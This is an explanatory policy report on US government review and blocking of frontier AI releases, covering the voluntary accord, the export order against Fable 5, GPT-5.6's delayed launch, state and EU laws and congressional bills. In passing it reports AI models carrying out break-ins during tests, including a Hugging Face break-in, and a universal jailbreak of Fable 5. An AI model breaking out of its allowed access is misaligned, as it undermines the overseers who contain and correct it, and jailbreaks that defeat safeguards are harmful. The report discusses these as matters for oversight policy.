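On December 3 the administration met the six companies and announced deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce a process for setting up the internal controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer than the others, as the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the same day.

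The first deadline left four weeks to hire an auditor. That should be manageable for companies that already have safety teams and work with outside evaluators, but it leaves little time to agree on what the auditor may see. The January standards will matter more, because an auditor can only check a company against a standard, and the companies are writing the standards themselves.

Under the accord, nobody outside a company can delay a release, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord is useful mainly because its controls apply during training, before the government's 30-day window opens, so they might catch break-ins like those that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests.

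Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On October 4 he also created a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy and deal with the companies. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February. El Cronista found nothing giving the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The signatories said it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law.

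### Is the review voluntary?

Critics on the left and the right say the review of new models amounts to licensing. Conner, who makes the longest case, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they did, because the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. He sees the June order against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the government forced a rival's models offline.

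Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. He and Conner disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so their agreement on this point is more persuasive.

The administration says that companies choose to take part. Trump's order explicitly disclaims licensing, and a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". OpenAI also said it showed restraint in June because it expected to benefit. No company is known to have suffered for declining a review under the framework.

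But no company is known to have declined one, either. A licensing authority can withhold permission and punish those who go ahead without it. In June, OpenAI wanted to launch openly but waited until officials agreed, as a company would if it needed permission. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had launched anyway, though the export order had given it good reason not to.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It fits the autumn less well, when several strong models came out with no reported government limits on which customers could use them. The administration could make its own account considerably stronger by publishing the seven-page document.

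OpenAI had less procedural protection in June than an applicant for an ordinary licence, who can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not find out if it did. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a similar warning from an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who feared that officials could use the choice of partners as a weapon.

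### Proposals for a public and mandatory review

Many critics want the government to test models and object only to how it does so. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls for rigorous tests under published rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, as saying that oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A coalition of groups from the left and right has also asked the government to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

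De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the most practical version of this position. She accepts that governments have long reviewed technology with both civilian and military uses, and asks what a fair review would need:

- **Coverage.** A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it.
- **Time.** The review should have a maximum length, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.
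- **Access.** The government should publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models by August, and nobody had published how officials chose them.
- **Appeal.** A developer should get a written explanation and be able to challenge it before a different authority.
- **Disclosure.** The public should at least learn each year how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

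De Mooy's second proposal would change the most. OpenAI had to wait for approval in July, but under her rule officials would have had to act to hold the model back, and someone could then have asked them why.

A public rule on which models are covered is the hardest to write. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in American proposals and 10²⁵ in the European Union. A developer can calculate this figure in advance. But as algorithms improve, new models below the threshold can match the capabilities of earlier models above it, and further training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use a published threshold only to decide which models to examine, then test what those models can do.

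Semafor's *View* offers the best argument for secrecy, although it also suggests that there is little to hide. Nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the review mostly gives the government an early look at what new models can do, including hacking abilities that it might want to use itself. That possible use is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, as is the risk that developers would train their models to pass. Neither reason justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the length of a review. American export rules, for example, have long specified the key lengths at which encryption needs a licence without revealing how the government breaks codes.

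Publication alone would not extend a voluntary review to major developers that decline to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified in July. The companies most likely to cooperate are those with government contracts to protect or a recent example of government intervention in mind. If a reckless developer skipped the review, officials would have to either allow the release or use a power like the one they used against Anthropic.

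## Who has the legal power to stop a release

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose information but leave the release decision to them. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, because it includes a power to restrict or recall a model. American officials had no such law in June 2026, so they used export rules written for goods and technical data. It is doubtful that those rules cover a model running on its developer's own servers.

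### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presents it as a transparency measure that also protects whistleblowers.

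The law gave California no role in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic had published its system card on launch day. Amazon's jailbreak had injured nobody and did not involve a model deceiving its developer, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires disclosure but does not give the state power to stop a release. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The amended law closely follows SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

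The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and they normally bring in independent evaluators. They also promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves.

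The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on August 2, 2026. It can run its own evaluation of a model and then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, this is a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
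| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU and about $1 million per violation in California. Even the EU does not require approval before a launch, and a developer that obeyed a recall there could still sell the model everywhere else.

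California may go further. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build better AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours. These are still proposals, and legislators can start introducing bills on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

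### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

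Both grounds require an export. When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border.

The government has several arguments that this is enough. Export law covers intangible information as well as goods, and section 4817 expressly lets the department act by informing a single company that it needs a licence. Foreign laboratories can also train their own models on another model's answers, a process called distillation, so access may gradually transfer the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item.

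Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not alone release it. The regulations on exports to foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation, like that reconstruction, is laborious and incomplete. Rozenshtein's theory does not fit the letter well either, because the letter named two models rather than particular answers or a controlled item they might help to make.

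A further problem is that the department itself treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority. The House has passed the bill, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes write a law just to settle a doubt.

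The order was also much broader than the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

The arguments against the order are stronger for customers than for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because those employees receive the technology itself.

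Commerce could also revive a January 2025 Biden administration rule that created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models. The Harvard essay describes the rule as rescinded, but The National Law Review found that the Trump administration had only announced that it would stop enforcing the rule and had never removed the text. Reviving it would help the government stop a developer from copying weights to a foreign data centre, but would do little about customers who only send questions to a model.

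### Free speech, procedure and the missing ruling

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model might count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from economic sanctions.

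That protection is part of sanctions law, which the June letter did not cite. The export regulations have a separate exception for widely distributed software, which the Harvard essay presents as a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exception may not apply, however, because millions of people could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy.

A developer could also argue directly that a restriction violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No comparable decision settles whether a model's weights or answers receive the same protection. Even if they do, the government can restrict speech for a strong enough reason, and keeping cyber weapons from hostile intelligence services might qualify. Cutting off every foreigner for that purpose would be harder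 to justify.

Complaints about the order's haste and secrecy are politically powerful but hard to press in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. For an ordinary regulation, that law would normally have required notice, comments and a reasoned explanation, and a court could have enforced those duties. A challenger to the order has to show instead that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution.

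Section 4817 offers one ground for challenging the letter. It applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, but Commerce sent the letter without review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, maintains that such letters do not need that review. The government could also argue that it had already identified advanced AI as an emerging technology.

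No court is known to have ruled on any of this. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so a judge might dismiss the case as moot. Legion could reply that the government may impose the requirement again. Kessler gave that argument some support in July, when he said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported.

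The legal doubts did not help Anthropic much. A company that defies an order immediately risks criminal penalties, while a court may take weeks to decide whether the order was lawful. OpenAI had less to challenge, because it limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request rather than an order.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace this improvised power with an explicit one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

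| Proposal | How it could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Government evaluators test models inside companies, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | An advanced model needs a licence before release | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations assess models, and the government can block dangerous ones | July version in a House committee, with a revision under way |
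| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The Homeland Security Department can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | The government can block certain unsafe models, and the company can go to court | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Advanced work stops until safety rules exist, and superintelligence is banned permanently | Sanders plans to revive it in January |

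Of these, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest into a company's internal work. It would let CAISI, the department's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be the summer of 2028 if it became law in January 2027.

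None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress has not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto what they pass, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

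State powers are part of the negotiations. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to its sponsor's office, as reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan's revision would override only weaker state rules. Her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

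### Testing the proposals on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In his November essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Anthropic currently imposes a 14-day wait on itself. According to CyberScoop, rather than ration computing power, Amodei would block training and release until safeguards are ready, which he thinks rewards companies for building safer technology.

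Mandatory testing might not have stopped the release of Fable 5, since government agencies had reportedly approved the model before Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak. A law therefore also needs a procedure for handling new evidence about a model already in use.

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in October contains one. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes these steps:

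1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. The evaluator tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal judge to suspend the model.

The risk would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Amazon's demonstration on simple flaws would almost certainly have fallen short of that threshold. Officials might have had a better case with evidence that a foreign intelligence service was about to use the model. But the procedure could be too slow for a universal jailbreak that is already spreading online, since three days could pass before the department heard about it.

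The repeatable process OpenAI requested in June would have helped with GPT-5.6 if it had included a deadline. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the company has also described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. Common Dreams found OpenAI's proposals less detailed than Amodei's, which makes them harder to test against either case.

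The Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposes rules for orders like the one in June. The Commerce Department would first publish its criteria, including how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how the company can appeal. The department's export bureau could then restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. To suspend public access, the government would need a finding of broad, ongoing harm, which would have to reach the relevant committees in Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

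The 30-day limit would have made no difference to Fable 5, which was back after 19 days. The requirement to find broad and ongoing harm would have mattered, because nobody has publicly identified any harm from the model in its first three days. But that requirement may be too strict. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, officials should not have to wait for such harm before they act.

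The MONITOR bill would have given OpenAI's 13-day wait a legal basis. That would be an improvement only if the regulator published its requirements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what the requirements were.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered either model. It applies to a system only if training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, the revenue requirement excludes any new model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in such a test.

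The case of GPT-5.6 shows that if a law regulates only formal orders, as some proposals would, officials could still ask a company to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to require officials to disclose such requests or forbid them outside the legal process.

### Objections to a power to block

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who defended the June order, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large companies will help write expensive rules that only they can afford to follow. Most proposals apply only to the biggest developers or the most advanced models, which protects small firms for now, but a growing competitor would face the costs just as it began to threaten the large companies.

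Capture could also happen through the evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay the organisations that assess them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". California's panel suggested that state officials could assign the auditors instead. Anthropic would also benefit from two other provisions in its draft, which would override some state rules and prevent other federal agencies from suspending models under the new framework.

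Political abuse is a more immediate concern after June. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, whose office sent the letter to Anthropic, block releases. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's sponsors promise targeted emergency authority for a "serious and immediate danger" and due process for companies. The CAISI finding that the Atlantic Council demands would help, but CAISI belongs to the same department and, according to the think tank, has too little money and no confirmed director. Review by a judge is probably the better protection, if the judge can act within days.

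Any review also delays useful products, and defenders lose the most if an order cuts off everyone. The government can grant exemptions, as it did in the June 26 letter that let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. A law could make such exemptions automatic for hospitals, utilities and the people who maintain critical software. Officials would then have to decide who qualifies, which would give them another chance to play favourites.

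Foreign customers also have reason to object. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it, The National Law Review reports.

### Open weights and Chinese developers

Customers who fear that switch can download a Chinese model, whose release American officials can neither approve nor undo. Under the dormant 2025 export rule, the US claims authority over some foreign models trained on American chips, but only those with closed weights. The EU can order a company to stop offering an open model in Europe, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

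CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged another, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. Later that month Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and its developer, Moonshot AI, promised to publish the weights. One leaderboard covers much less than CAISI's comparison, but the result suggests the gap is shorter than six months in some skills. Chinese models are presumably further behind the models that American companies keep internal.

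Suppose an open-weight model with the same hacking ability will appear 180 days after an American company finishes its own. OpenAI's 13-day wait would have used about 7% of that lead, and a full 30-day review would use a sixth. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what happens during it. If defenders get the American model immediately and the public gets it after 30 days, defenders have a month's head start on the public. For another 150 days, most attackers still have to get past the model's safeguards. If nobody outside the company can use the model during the review, defenders lose 30 of their 180 days, though the company may use the time to improve its safeguards.

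Delaying a release could also slow rivals who learn by distillation, because they would have to wait for the model's answers before copying them. Otherwise, the delay does not change when the open model is released. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them, so even a well-used delay of a month would leave many unrepaired for the next model to find.
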